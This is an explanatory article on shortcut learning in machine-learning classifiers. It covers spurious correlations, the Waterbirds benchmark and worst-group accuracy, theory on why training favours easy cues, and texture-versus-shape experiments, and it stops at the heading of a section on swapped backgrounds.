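# How image and text classifiers err when they rely on spurious or minimal cues

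## What a shortcut is and how classifier errors are counted

A classifier is a trained model that assigns each input, such as a photograph or a sentence, to one of a fixed set of classes. In *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) examined a classifier that sorted photographs into classes such as "horse", "car" and "train". It was trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a public collection of 9,963 pictures, and its accuracy was excellent for the time. The researchers computed heatmaps of how much each pixel contributed to an answer. On some horse pictures, the pixels that contributed most were in the lower left corner, over a small tag giving the picture's source. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag. When the researchers cut it out, the evidence for "horse" weakened sharply, and when they pasted it onto a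 photograph of a Ferrari, the answer changed from "car" to "horse".

The same team tested a neural network on the same pictures. It also scored well, but its heatmaps were brightest over the horse and rider, and removing the tag hardly affected its answers. Accuracy alone did not reveal this difference. The network also had a fault: it recognised some aeroplanes by the strips of plain blue that software had added at the edges to make the pictures square. The team missed this when they went through the heatmaps by hand and found it only with an automated analysis.

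Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic at exhibitions in Germany in the early 20th century. In 1907, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that it was responding to involuntary changes in the questioner's posture and face. Researchers still call a model's reliance on such cues the Clever Hans effect, as in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026).

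### Training, testing and the error rate

Developers build a classifier from examples whose classes are already on record. They usually split these at random into a training set, from which the model learns, and a test set, which they hold back. The ordinary way to train is empirical risk minimisation (ERM). It looks for the model settings θ that give the lowest average loss over the n training examples:

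$$\hat{\theta}_{\text{ERM}} = \arg\min_{\theta} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; (x_i, y_i))$$

Here x is an input, y is its recorded class, and the loss ℓ grows as the classifier gives less probability to y. After training, developers run the classifier on the test set. The error rate is the share of test examples on which its answer differs from the recorded class, and accuracy is one minus the error rate.

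The formula doesn't depend on how the classifier arrives at an answer. The classifier can use any cue, meaning any property of the input that helps predict the class. Some cues are core features, which are part of what the class means, such as the shape of a horse. Other cues are not part of that meaning, such as the source tag that helps predict "horse" in PASCAL VOC.

A random split between training and test data does not show whether a classifier has learned the intended rule or a shortcut. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) demonstrates this with a toy problem in which a small neural network has to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. A classifier could sort these pictures correctly by shape, by position or by the number of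 white pixels, since the moons are smaller. A test set from the same source has the same regularities, so all three rules work there too. The network had learned position, and when the researchers put the shapes in other places, it did no better than guessing.

A rule like this is a shortcut. It works on the benchmark, the standard test researchers use to compare models, but fails when the accompanying pattern changes. Geirhos and colleagues point out that the network could not have inferred from its training pictures which rule its makers intended. People expect shape to matter before they see the pictures.

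### What makes a correlation spurious

A shortcut exploits a spurious correlation, and researchers disagree about what that is. In statistics the term means a correlation without causation, often because a third factor causes both variables, but few people who work on classifiers use it that way. Bell and Wang (2026), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, reviewed 287 papers and recorded the grounds each gave for calling a correlation spurious. Only 4% relied on causation. The most common ground was that the correlation fails to carry over to new data (44%), followed by the cue's irrelevance to the task (36%), social or ethical harm (28%), and departure from how a person would do the task (18%). A paper could count under several headings.

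*Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) formally defines a spurious attribute by how it occurs with classes in the training data. The attribute must be "non-predictive" of the class and occur with more than one class. If the task is to sort waterbirds from landbirds, a water background qualifies because it also appears behind some landbirds. "Non-predictive" is an awkward word here because a background that matches the class in 95% of pictures predicts it very well, and the paper's own explanation of why training goes wrong depends on a strong correlation between the spurious attribute and the class.

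Steinmann and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, object that the strength of a correlation should not decide whether a cue counts as a shortcut. Suppose every waterbird picture in a dataset bears a photographer's signature and no landbird picture does. The definition by Ye and colleagues does not cover this cue because its correlation with the class is perfect. Yet a classifier that relied on the signature could not tell waterbirds from landbirds in anyone else's photographs.

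Steinmann and colleagues therefore start from the task. Someone has to state which features are relevant to it, and any correlation between another feature and the class is then spurious, however strong. They also sort these correlations by origin. Some exist in the world; for example, waterbirds really do spend more time on water. Others, like the signature, come from how someone collected the pictures.

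Their approach seems sounder for deciding what counts as a shortcut, but it means that no calculation on the data can show a correlation to be spurious. As they acknowledge, the same background would be relevant if the aim were to sort birds by habitat. The narrower definition is still useful in practice, because when the correlation is imperfect, the dataset contains some pictures that break it, and researchers can measure how the classifier does on those. If the correlation is perfect, they have to find or make such pictures first. A working definition of a spurious correlation that covers both cases is a link between a cue and the class that holds in the training data, is not part of the task, and may fail elsewhere.

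Anyone who says that a shortcut fails "elsewhere" needs to specify which data they mean, because no correlation holds in every conceivable dataset. Bell and Wang complain that researchers who demand correlations that generalise rarely name the data those correlations should generalise to.

### Other reasons for a wrong answer

Shortcuts are easy to confuse with overfitting, in which a model fits peculiarities of its training examples that do not recur in a test set from the same source. Overfitting lowers accuracy on that test set, so standard testing reveals it, but a shortcut can leave that accuracy high. Lapuschkin and colleagues write that their horse classifier had "overfitted" the dataset, with the word in quotation marks. The quotation marks are appropriate because the classifier did well on its test set.

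An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, typically by an amount too small to see, to make a model answer wrongly. Geirhos and colleagues argue that such alterations act on predictive patterns in the image that people cannot see, and that adversarial examples are at least partly a result of shortcut learning. But shortcuts can also cause errors without an attacker. For example, a classifier that relies on the background can misclassify an unaltered photograph of a duck on a lawn. Attackers can also plant a shortcut by adding pictures with a small coloured patch and a false class label to the training set. The trained model then assigns that class to images containing the patch. Security researchers call this a backdoor, and Steinmann and colleagues count it as a deliberately created spurious correlation.

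Datasets can also contain label errors, where the recorded class is wrong or leaves out another class that also fits. A correct prediction may then be counted as an error, which happens even in ImageNet, the best-known image benchmark.

### Waterbirds and worst-group accuracy

To measure reliance on a cue, researchers need data in which they know the cue's value for every example. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built such a dataset, called Waterbirds, in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut birds out of photographs covering 200 species and pasted each one onto a new background. They labeled seabirds and waterfowl "waterbird" and all other species "landbird". The water backgrounds show ocean or lakes, and the land backgrounds show bamboo or broadleaf forest. In the training set, 95% of the birds in each class have the matching background.

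A group is all the examples that share one class and one value of the spurious cue, which here is the background. Class and background together make four groups. The training counts below are from *ExMap* (2024), and the test counts are from *HSFM* (Yazdan Parast, Islam and colleagues, 2026).

| Group | Training pictures | Test pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 2,255 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 2,255 |
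| Waterbird on land | 56 | 642 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 642 |
| Total | 4,795 | 5,794 |

Sagawa and colleagues split each class in the test set evenly between the backgrounds so that they could measure accuracy on the rare groups more precisely. If they had kept the 95% rule, the test set would have held about 64 waterbirds on land instead of 642. A measured accuracy of 60% has a standard error of about six percentage points on 64 pictures and about two points on 642.

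The usual score on such data is worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever group the classifier handles worst. For a classifier f and groups g it is

$$\text{WGA}(f) = \min_{g}\ \text{Acc}_g(f)$$

where Acc is the share of that group's examples that f gets right. Computing it requires a group label for each test example, an annotation saying which value of the spurious cue the example has.

### A classifier that uses only the background

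A classifier that can detect only whether the background is water or land has four possible rules. On the Waterbirds training set, always answering "landbird" gives 1,113 errors, and always answering "waterbird" gives 3,682. Answering "waterbird" for water and "landbird" for land gives 240 errors (184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land), and the reverse rule gives 4,555. Training that minimises errors will lead the classifier to the rule with 240 errors, which is wrong on 5% of the pictures.

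Let p be the share of pictures in a dataset whose background matches the class. The classifier is right on only those pictures, so its error rate is 1 − p. On new pictures with p = 0.95, the error rate is 5%. On the balanced Waterbirds test set, p is 0.5 and the error rate is 50%. If someone photographed mostly ducks on lawns and sparrows by the sea, so that p fell to 0.05, the error rate would be 95%. The classifier is the same in all three cases, but the distribution of the data differs. Researchers call such a difference between training data and later data a distribution shift.

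Its worst-group accuracy, by contrast, stays at zero because it misclassifies every waterbird on land and every landbird on water, whether these make up a twentieth of the data or nearly all of it. The average error rate depends on how common these groups are, so an average from a single dataset can be misleading.

Collecting more pictures of the same kind would not help this classifier, because its error rate, 1 − p, does not depend on the number of training examples. With 4,795 pictures a developer can estimate p to within about 0.3 percentage points (one standard error), and with a hundred times as many to within 0.03, but the better estimate leads to the same rule and the same errors. This argument does not fully apply to real networks, which have access to the bird as well as the background. A dataset a hundred times larger would contain about 24,000 pictures that break the pattern instead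 of 240, and a network might learn from those. Still, Geirhos and colleagues find that adding data rarely removes opportunities for shortcuts, because the same biases recur in large collections.

Sagawa and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a standard image network, on Waterbirds with ERM. After one pass through the training set, its average accuracy was 93.8% and its worst-group accuracy was 6.7%, close to the 95% and 0% that the imaginary background-only classifier would score. Training for 300 passes raised the average to 97.3% and worst-group accuracy to 60.0%. The averages are weighted to match the training proportions, so they apply to p = 0.95. Between the two networks, average accuracy differed by 3.5 points and worst-group accuracy by more than 53. Waterbirds on land make up only 1.2% of the training data, so a classifier that got all of them wrong would lose little more than a point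 on the weighted average.

With longer training, the network also overfit. It reached 100% accuracy on every group in the training set, including the 56 waterbirds on land, but misclassified 40% of the new pictures in its worst group. It had fitted the exceptions in the training set without learning a rule that covered new ones. A model can therefore rely on a shortcut and overfit at the same time, with the overfitting confined to groups too small to lower the average accuracy much.

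Baselines also vary between studies. Yazdan Parast and colleagues report 74.6% worst-group accuracy for their own ERM-trained ResNet-50. They raised this to 93.1% by adjusting only the final layer. This suggests that the earlier layers already encoded plenty of information about the bird, but the final layer used it poorly.

The same gap appears outside bird pictures. Sagawa and colleagues tested a classifier on recognising blond hair in photographs of celebrities, where few of the blond people are men. Its accuracy was 94.8% on average and 41.1% in the worst group. They also tested a language model on deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In the training data, words such as "never" tend to accompany contradictions. The model's accuracy was 82.5% on average and 65.7% in the worst group.

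### What different experiments can answer

Group accuracies show where a classifier fails, but only for cues that someone has labeled. To test whether a classifier uses a particular cue, researchers change that cue and leave the rest of the input alone, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did with the source tag. Masking nearly all of the input shows how little is enough for a confident answer. Sometimes the part that remains means nothing to people, a result known as overinterpretation. In a partial-input test, researchers withhold something the task is supposed to require, such as the passage in a reading test. A high score then shows that the benchmark contains cues that give away the answers, though a model given the full input may not use them.

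Testing a classifier on data from a new source, such as another hospital, shows how far its accuracy falls in practice. The two sources usually differ in several ways, so the fall alone does not identify the cue responsible. Human annotators can also correct the labels of a test set, which shows how many of the recorded errors were real but does not change the classifier. Annotating the training set, for example by marking the pictures that break the pattern, can produce a different classifier, and testing it on the rare groups shows whether it makes fewer mistakes.

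## Theory: why training favours the easier cue

A network trained on Waterbirds could reach the lowest possible error by using only the bird. A model with just two inputs shows why ordinary training can produce a different classifier.

### A worked example with two features

Let the class y be +1 or −1. The core feature equals y in every example. The shortcut is +4 or −4, and its sign matches y in 95% of examples. Logistic regression gives each feature a weight, adds up the weighted features and predicts the sign of the sum. Multiplying the sum by y gives the margin, which is positive when the prediction is right and grows with the model's confidence. The margin is w_c + 4w_s when the two features agree and w_c − 4w_s when they conflict, so the average loss is

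$$L = 0.95\,\log\!\left(1+e^{-(w_c+4w_s)}\right) + 0.05\,\log\!\left(1+e^{-(w_c-4w_s)}\right)$$

Gradient descent starts from zero weights here and repeatedly adjusts each weight to lower the loss, in proportion to the slope. At the start, the slope is 0.5 for the core weight and 0.5 × 4 × (0.95 − 0.05) = 1.8 for the shortcut weight, which is 3.6 times as large. With a learning rate η, the first step gives w_c = 0.5η and w_s = 1.8η. On an example where the features conflict, the margin after this step is 0.5η − 7.2η = −6.7η, so the model gets every such example wrong, whatever the learning rate.

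The shortcut's size affects the margin twice, because it steepens the slope that sets the shortcut's weight and then multiplies that weight. With a shortcut that is 95% reliable and both features at size 1, the first step would give conflicting examples a margin of 0.5η − 0.45η = 0.05η. Making the shortcut only about 6% larger than the core feature is enough to turn that margin negative.

With a learning rate of 0.1, training goes on like this:

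| Steps | Core weight | Shortcut weight | Margin, features agree | Margin, features conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.77 | −0.67 |
| 20 | 0.32 | 0.63 | 2.8 | −2.2 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.56 | 3.2 | −1.3 |
| 300 | 2.1 | 0.44 | 3.9 | 0.4 |

Accuracy is 95% from the first step until roughly step 240, when it jumps to 100%. After that, the shortcut weight settles near 0.37, while the core weight grows without limit. This is an instance of a general rule that Soudry and colleagues proved in 2018. If some linear classifier gets every training example right, gradient descent on the logistic loss slowly turns the weight vector towards the maximum-margin solution, which is the shortest weight vector that gives every example a margin of at least 1. Here the margin conditions are w_c + 4w_s ≥ 1 and w_c − 4w_s ≥ 1. Adding them gives w_c ≥ 1, so the shortest solution is w_c = 1 and w_s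 = 0, which uses only the core feature.

In this model, the shortcut matters only if training stops early. But the Waterbirds network still did poorly on its worst group after it had fitted every training picture, so the model leaves out something that affects real networks.

One possible cause is noise in the core feature. Suppose the core feature matches the class in only 90% of examples, as it might if branches hid some of the birds, and its errors are independent of the shortcut's. The best prediction weights each cue by its log odds, which are ln 9 ≈ 2.2 for the core feature and ln 19 ≈ 2.9 for the shortcut. It therefore follows the shortcut whenever the two conflict, and further training on the same kind of data will not change that. If the core feature were 98% reliable (log odds of 3.9), the best prediction would follow it in conflicts but would always give the shortcut some weight.

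### Memorised exceptions

Shortcuts also persist when the core feature is perfect, so noise in that feature cannot be the whole explanation. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, studied almost the same linear model with 298 extra inputs of random noise. The core feature always matched the class, while the shortcut was ten times as large and matched it in 90% of the 1,000 training examples. After 50,000 passes through the data, the model had 100% training accuracy. On test data where the shortcut matched the class 10% of the time, it scored below 40%, worse than guessing. It correctly classified about 90% of new examples where the shortcut matched the class and about 30% of those where it did not.

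The noise makes every training example unique, so a model can recognise the exceptions one by one. Doing so can take a shorter weight vector than using the core feature, and training prefers short weight vectors. The earlier shortcut of size 4 gives an example, with 200 training examples, ten of them exceptions, and 1,000 noise inputs. Using the core feature alone requires a weight of 1, so the squared length is 1. Using the shortcut requires a weight of only 1/4, with a squared length of 0.06, but leaves the ten exceptions with a margin of −1. Raising one of them to +1 through its own noise pattern adds about 4/1,000 to the squared length, so all ten add 0.04. The total is about 0.10, and although overlap between the noise patterns raises it somewhat, it stays well below 1. The maximum-margin solution therefore relies mostly on the shortcut and memorises the exceptions, which does not help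 it classify exceptions it has not seen.

Puli and colleagues proved more generally that, with high probability, the shortcut contributes more to the score than the core feature does. The result holds when exceptions make up less than a tenth of a large enough training set, there are enough inputs relative to the number of exceptions, and the shortcut is large enough. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur had already described both routes in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2021): the long delay in the two-feature example, and the small weight norm needed to combine a shortcut with memorised exceptions.

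Memorisation also links shortcuts to overparameterisation, meaning that a model has more adjustable weights than training examples. In a 2020 paper, Sagawa, Raghunathan, Koh and Liang found that enlarging a network beyond the point where it fits all its training data could lower the average error but raise the error in the worst-performing group, even when training counted rare groups more heavily. They suggested that large models tend towards the solution that requires memorising the fewest examples. A model can rely on a shortcut without being overparameterised, as in Puli and colleagues' experiment, where the model had 300 weights for 1,000 examples. Their theorem compares the number of inputs with the number of exceptions, which was only about 100 in that experiment.

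If unequal margins cause shortcut reliance, equalising them might prevent it. Puli and colleagues proved that in their setting, with fewer input dimensions than training examples, a linear model with the same margin on every training example must use only the core feature. They designed loss functions that stop rewarding increases in margin beyond a threshold, and these reduced shortcut reliance in several image and text tasks.

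Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, show that this can fail. The neural tangent kernel (NTK) is a tool for analysing very wide networks. Such a network changes so little during training that its output is nearly a linear function of its parameters, and a fixed measure of similarity between inputs, the kernel, determines what it learns. The kernel's eigenfunctions are patterns that the network learns independently, at speeds set by their eigenvalues. For a linear network and data in Gaussian clusters, Lim and colleagues proved that patterns belonging to larger clusters have larger eigenvalues, so the network learns them sooner. When the cluster centres are at right angles, the final weight on each cluster's pattern, leaving aside its sign, is

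$$w_k = \frac{\pi_k \lVert\mu_k\rVert}{\bar\sigma^2 + \pi_k \lVert\mu_k\rVert^2}$$

where π is the cluster's share of the data, μ its centre, and σ̄² the average variance within clusters. Without any variance, the share cancels out and small clusters count as much as large ones. With a variance of 1 and centres at distance 1, a cluster holding 47.5% of the data gets a weight of 0.32 and one holding 2.5% gets 0.02. This result assumes squared loss, which already penalises margins that are too large. The two papers differ because Puli and colleagues' core feature has the same value in every example of a class, so equal margins are attainable. In spread-out clusters they generally are not.

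### Simple features and available features

The models so far have all been linear. Nonlinear networks add a further bias towards features that are easy to compute. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, measured a feature's complexity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify by that feature alone. Their most telling experiment combined one simple feature that predicted the class with 95% accuracy and many complex features, each of which predicted it perfectly but had the two classes alternating along seven bands. The networks scored about 95% on test data. When the researchers scrambled the simple feature, accuracy fell to 50%, so the networks were not using the complex features at all. Yet the same networks reached 100% when trained without the simple feature. A search over learning rates, batch sizes and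 other settings made no difference.

The team found the same preference using images with a handwritten digit above a photograph. Zeros always appeared above cars and ones above trucks. Four standard image networks relied entirely on the digit, and scrambling the photographs did not affect their performance, although one of those networks could distinguish cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when given only the photographs.

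Shah and colleagues' theorem covers less than their experiments. It applies to a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. The data contain a linear feature, a three-band feature and noise, and both features predict the class perfectly. After a fixed number of training steps, the network has almost no test error, and its weights on the three-band feature have barely moved from their initial values. The theorem therefore explains which feature the network learns when both are equally predictive. The evidence that a network can favour a simple feature over a more reliable one comes from experiments. "Simple" also has a precise meaning for the banded data that it lacks for photographs. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that earlier demonstrations used semi-synthetic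 data because there was no general definition of a feature, and they define one for networks with a single hidden layer.

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguish a feature's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the class, from its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it. They varied the two independently in synthetic data and compared each network's reliance on the shortcut with that of the statistically best classifier, because some reliance can be justified when the features are correlated. When a shortcut with 85% predictivity was 64 times as large as a core feature with 90%, networks relied on the shortcut far more than the best classifier did, and this excess was greater in deeper networks. In images of a coloured circle and a coloured square, making the less predictive shape larger was enough to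 shift a standard network towards it.

"On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning" proves, for wide two-layer networks in the kernel approximation, that a linear network has no bias toward the more available feature, while a ReLU network is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product aμ. The factor a is the feature's availability, and μ increases with its predictivity. For predictivities of 0.85 and 0.90, μ is 1.04 and 1.28, so a ReLU network favours the less predictive feature once it is more than about 1.24 times as available as the other. This result gives the direction of the bias but not its strength. The difference in sensitivity first appears in a ninth-order derivative, and the derivation approximates the ReLU kernel by a quadratic and assumes that the features vary little within each class.

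The absence of bias in linear networks need not contradict Puli and colleagues, because Hermann and colleagues' theorem describes learning from the whole data distribution, where there are no individual exceptions to memorise. The theorem also does not cover the early stage of training, when even the two-feature model relies on its shortcut.

### When one feature slows the learning of another

In the two-feature example, learning the shortcut also slows the learning of the core feature. By step 20 the model is confident about the examples where the two features agree, and each of these examples contributes about a ninth as much to the gradient as it did at the start. The core weight now grows by 0.01 per step instead of 0.05. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect gradient starvation, because frequent features deprive rarer ones of gradient.

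In *Gradient Starvation*, Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020) defined the effect formally. One feature starves another if strengthening the first reduces the trained network's response to the second. They proved that this happens in a wide network with two coupled features of unequal strength, trained on the logistic loss with a penalty on large weights. In a small demonstration, they shifted the training points slightly so that a straight line could just separate the classes, and the network then ignored one of its two useful inputs. Common remedies such as dropout and weight decay did not help, but a penalty on the size of the network's outputs did. They note that starvation can also be useful, since it keeps a network from fitting weak features that are only noise.

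Starvation also lets the exceptions dominate, because the majority's gradient has faded. In the two-feature example, the shortcut weight stops growing when the 95% and the 5% pull on it equally hard, so at that point each exception pulls 19 times as hard as each ordinary example. Chou and Hoang (2026), in *When Data Imbalance Helps*, argue that this pull can drive a network to the correct rule. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to say whether the sum of five integers is odd or even. The shortcut was whether the largest integer is odd or even. When the shortcut matched the answer in 90% of the training examples, 23 of 30 two-layer networks learned the rule, compared with none of 30 when it matched in half. For one-layer networks, raising the match from half to 90% reduced the number that learned the rule from 10 of 30 to none.

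Chou and Hoang call the underlying condition shortcut saturation. Their result does not show that shortcuts are harmless. At a match of 50%, the shortcut carries no information about the answer, so it cannot explain why those networks failed. The arithmetic task was hard, and the imbalance somehow helped. A run counted as a success if it got every test example right at any checkpoint, and with stronger weight decay, 15 of 21 successful runs later lost the rule. Chou and Hoang describe their evidence for the mechanism as correlational.

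### Whether small batches help

Developers usually train with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the gradient from a small random batch at each step rather than computing it over the whole training set. Two papers from 2026 appear to contradict each other on how this affects a model's reliance on shortcuts.

*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) analyses a two-layer ReLU network whose inputs are strings of +1s and −1s. The class depends on whether the first two entries are equal, a rule known as exclusive-or (XOR), and neither entry is informative without the other. The third entry is the shortcut, which matches the class in most examples. The shortcut and XOR weights both grow exponentially at first, but the shortcut weights get a much larger initial increase. The network soon classifies most examples correctly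 by a large margin, so the gradient shrinks and the XOR weights almost stop growing. LaBonte and Muthukumar proved that after as many training steps as the network would need to learn XOR without a shortcut, its accuracy tends to 100% on examples where the shortcut matches the class and 0% on the rest as the strings get longer.

In *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) treat each training example as a player that can push the network towards either the core feature or the shortcut. Players switch to whichever strategy has been reducing their loss more. They prove that all players end up pushing towards the shortcut under full-batch training, but towards the core feature under small-batch training.

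Different assumptions explain much of the disagreement. The XOR proof requires batches considerably larger than the number of inputs, so that each batch average is close to the average over the whole distribution. It therefore describes something close to full-batch training, for which Li and colleagues also predict the shortcut. The proof also requires the share of exceptions to shrink towards zero as the number of inputs grows, and it covers a limited number of training steps, whereas Li and colleagues study the outcome of unlimited training. Most importantly, Li and colleagues assume that the network already contains separate subnetworks for the core feature and the shortcut. In the XOR proof, the network has to learn the core feature from scratch, and the shortcut prevents this.

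Comparing assumptions does not establish which result applies to real training, and the evidence for a batch-size effect is weak. On digits whose colour matched the class in 90% of cases, Li and colleagues report 97.10% test accuracy with full batches and 98.06% with batches of 128. The test set had the same colour pattern as the training set, so these accuracies are a poor measure of shortcut reliance. They also report that a direct measure of shortcut reliance fell as batches got smaller. However, Shah and colleagues included batch size in their search and found no setting that helped. Small batches are also not always necessary. When LaBonte and Muthukumar simulated a network with 100 inputs, batches of 5,000 and a sufficiently large, constant share of exceptions, several units learned the XOR rule around step 500.

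The share of exceptions mattered a great deal in those simulations. LaBonte and Muthukumar derive an approximate formula for when the XOR weight of a single idealised unit overtakes its shortcut weight. From a starting weight of 0.01, this takes about three times as long with 1% exceptions as with 5%. Even after the network learned the rule, some of its units still encoded the shortcut. This fits the earlier finding that adjusting only the final layer of a Waterbirds network can greatly improve its worst-group accuracy. In the extreme case covered by the proof, adjusting only the final layer would fail because the earlier layers would contain hardly any of the core feature.

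### How the amount of data changes the preferred feature

None of these accounts directly predicts what happens as the training set grows. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, do so by treating learning as data compression. To transmit the classes of N examples to someone who already has the inputs, a sender can describe a classifier and then correct its mistakes. The best classifier p minimises the total length of the message,

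$$L(p) + N \cdot D(p)$$

where L is the number of bits needed to describe the classifier and D is the average number of extra bits per example due to its imperfect predictions. A shortcut has a small L and a larger D. Suppose the core rule takes 1,000 bits more to describe than a shortcut with 95% accuracy, and makes no mistakes. The shortcut costs 0.29 extra bits per example, so the core rule becomes worthwhile at about 3,500 examples. Against a shortcut with 99% accuracy it takes about 12,400.

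This arithmetic may reconcile the account with Shah and colleagues' result. Without a shortcut, the network's only alternative to the core rule is guessing, which requires one bit per example to encode the labels, so the core rule gives a shorter description after only 1,000 examples. A training set can therefore be large enough for a network to learn a complex feature in isolation but too small for it to abandon a shortcut.

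More data can also do harm. Besides the shortcut and the core feature, Marty and colleagues consider complicated cues that reveal where an example came from, such as a set of watermarks specific to each source. If these cues improve prediction on the training data, a learner with enough examples will adopt them and may then fail on data from a new source. The theory therefore predicts that a network will learn the core feature only when the amount of data is between a lower and an upper limit. In tests on coloured digits with watermarks, networks moved between features in the predicted order. The theory's main assumption, that trained networks behave like ideal compressors, is a hypothesis that does not follow from gradient descent itself.

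### From small models to large ones

Proofs about small models are most useful for ruling out explanations. A model can rely on a shortcut even with a perfect core feature, enough capacity to use it and zero training error, as Puli and colleagues' linear model did. The proofs cannot show how strongly a large network will rely on a particular cue. The kernel results hold a network's features fixed while it learns, and the XOR proof starts from small random weights. A pretrained model starts with features learned from other data, and some core features may already be highly available to it. By Hermann and colleagues' reasoning, that should weaken the shortcut's advantage, but pretraining could also make a shortcut more available.

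Large models therefore have to be tested directly. Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026) did so in *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, using images in which fine texture carries most of the information, such as tissue slides and fabrics. Standard networks relied mainly on low frequencies, the gradual changes in brightness that come from shading or the camera. When the researchers removed some of these frequencies from the training and test images and retrained the networks, accuracy rose by up to 10% even on images from the original source. The unfiltered images had already contained more predictive detail, as in Shah and colleagues' synthetic data. Some large pretrained models showed the same weakness when the researchers trained a new final layer for them. Others largely avoided it, but they needed much more computation and were sometimes less accurate than a small network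 trained on the filtered images.

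## Image experiments that change one cue at a time

Some experiments change a single cue in an image and keep the rest fixed. Şirin and colleagues did this by filtering out some frequencies, and other researchers have changed textures or backgrounds or added small marks. The best-known of these experiments put texture and shape in conflict.

### Texture against shape

In 2019, Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues published *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. A CNN, or convolutional neural network, slides small filters across an image, and ResNet-50 is one example. The team used style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another, to make images such as an aeroplane covered in elephant skin. Their test has 1,280 of these images in 16 classes. A model's shape bias is the number of answers that match the shape, n_s, divided by the number that match either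 cue:

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{n_s}{n_s + n_t}$$

In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) report that adults score about 0.96, while neural networks typically score 0.2 to 0.4.

This ratio leaves out answers that match neither cue, so a model with 8% shape answers and 2% texture answers gets the same score, 0.8, as one with 80% and 20%. In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) let standard CNNs choose from all of ImageNet's classes. The networks named the shape in 4% of the images and the texture in 21%, so about three quarters of their answers matched neither. People had trouble with the images too. Their agreement on the textures was only 0.29, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

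Kim and colleagues built a new test from ten classes that people recognise by shape, such as clocks, and ten that they recognise by texture, such as strawberries. A standard ResNet-50 had a texture preference of 0.77 on the old images and 0.49 on the new ones. Six larger pretrained models, from the OpenCLIP and DINOv2 families, all preferred shape. The new images are clearer, but the test measures how well a model recognises each cue in its pure form, on different classes, so it does not show which cue determines the model's answer when one object has both.

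Another way to avoid the conflict is to weaken one cue and measure how much accuracy remains. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, used 800 ImageNet pictures from 16 classes. They disrupted shape by cutting each picture into a 3×3 or 6×6 grid and shuffling the pieces, smoothed away texture with a filter that keeps edges, and removed colour. Twenty people saw the same pictures for a fifth of a second each. The table shows accuracy on the altered pictures as a percentage of accuracy on the originals.

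| | 3×3 shuffle | 6×6 shuffle | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97 | 76 | 98 | 100 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83 | 28 | 80 | 92 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94 | 62 | 87 | 95 |
| Vision transformer | 93 | 64 | 92 | 98 |
| CLIP vision transformer | 96 | 76 | 95 | 98 |

A vision transformer divides an image into patches and lets information pass between any two of them. CLIP is a model trained to match images with their captions.

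Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs depend mainly on local shape (the outlines of parts) rather than texture. But their comparison is uneven, because by their own measurements the 6×6 shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape, while a smoothing filter nearly identical to the one they used left about half of the texture. A stronger texture filter might have lowered the networks' accuracy more. Most of the pictures were also ones that a ResNet-50 had classified with high confidence. The table does show that training matters, since the same ResNet-50 design kept 28% of its accuracy under one training recipe and 62% under another.

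Neither test directly measures whether a model uses the overall arrangement of an object's parts. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) tests this with generated pairs of pictures, each pair made from the same 16 square pieces in different orders. For example, the pieces form a wolf in one order and an elephant in another. A model scores only if it names both pictures correctly, which happens by chance about 1% of the time with nine classes. A vision transformer trained on ImageNet labels scored 24%. One of the same size trained on captioned images with a method called SigLIP scored 78%, although the two had nearly equal ImageNet accuracy. Training on style-transferred images, which greatly raises shape bias, hardly changed this score. A model's shape bias can therefore rise because the model uses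 texture less, even if it handles overall form no better.

Shape bias is easy to change through training. Lu and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on images that began blurred, faded and low in contrast and gradually became sharper, in a sequence based on measurements of how human sight develops. Shape bias rose from 0.34 to as much as 0.90. A milder schedule raised it to 0.70 and improved accuracy on ordinary pictures by two points. The researchers also tested the strongest version on abstract shapes hidden in the layout of a scene. It identified the shape in 36% of images, compared with 15% for ChatGPT-4o and 21% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. The training improved the use of overall form, but the model still missed most of the hidden shapes.

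### Swapped backgrounds

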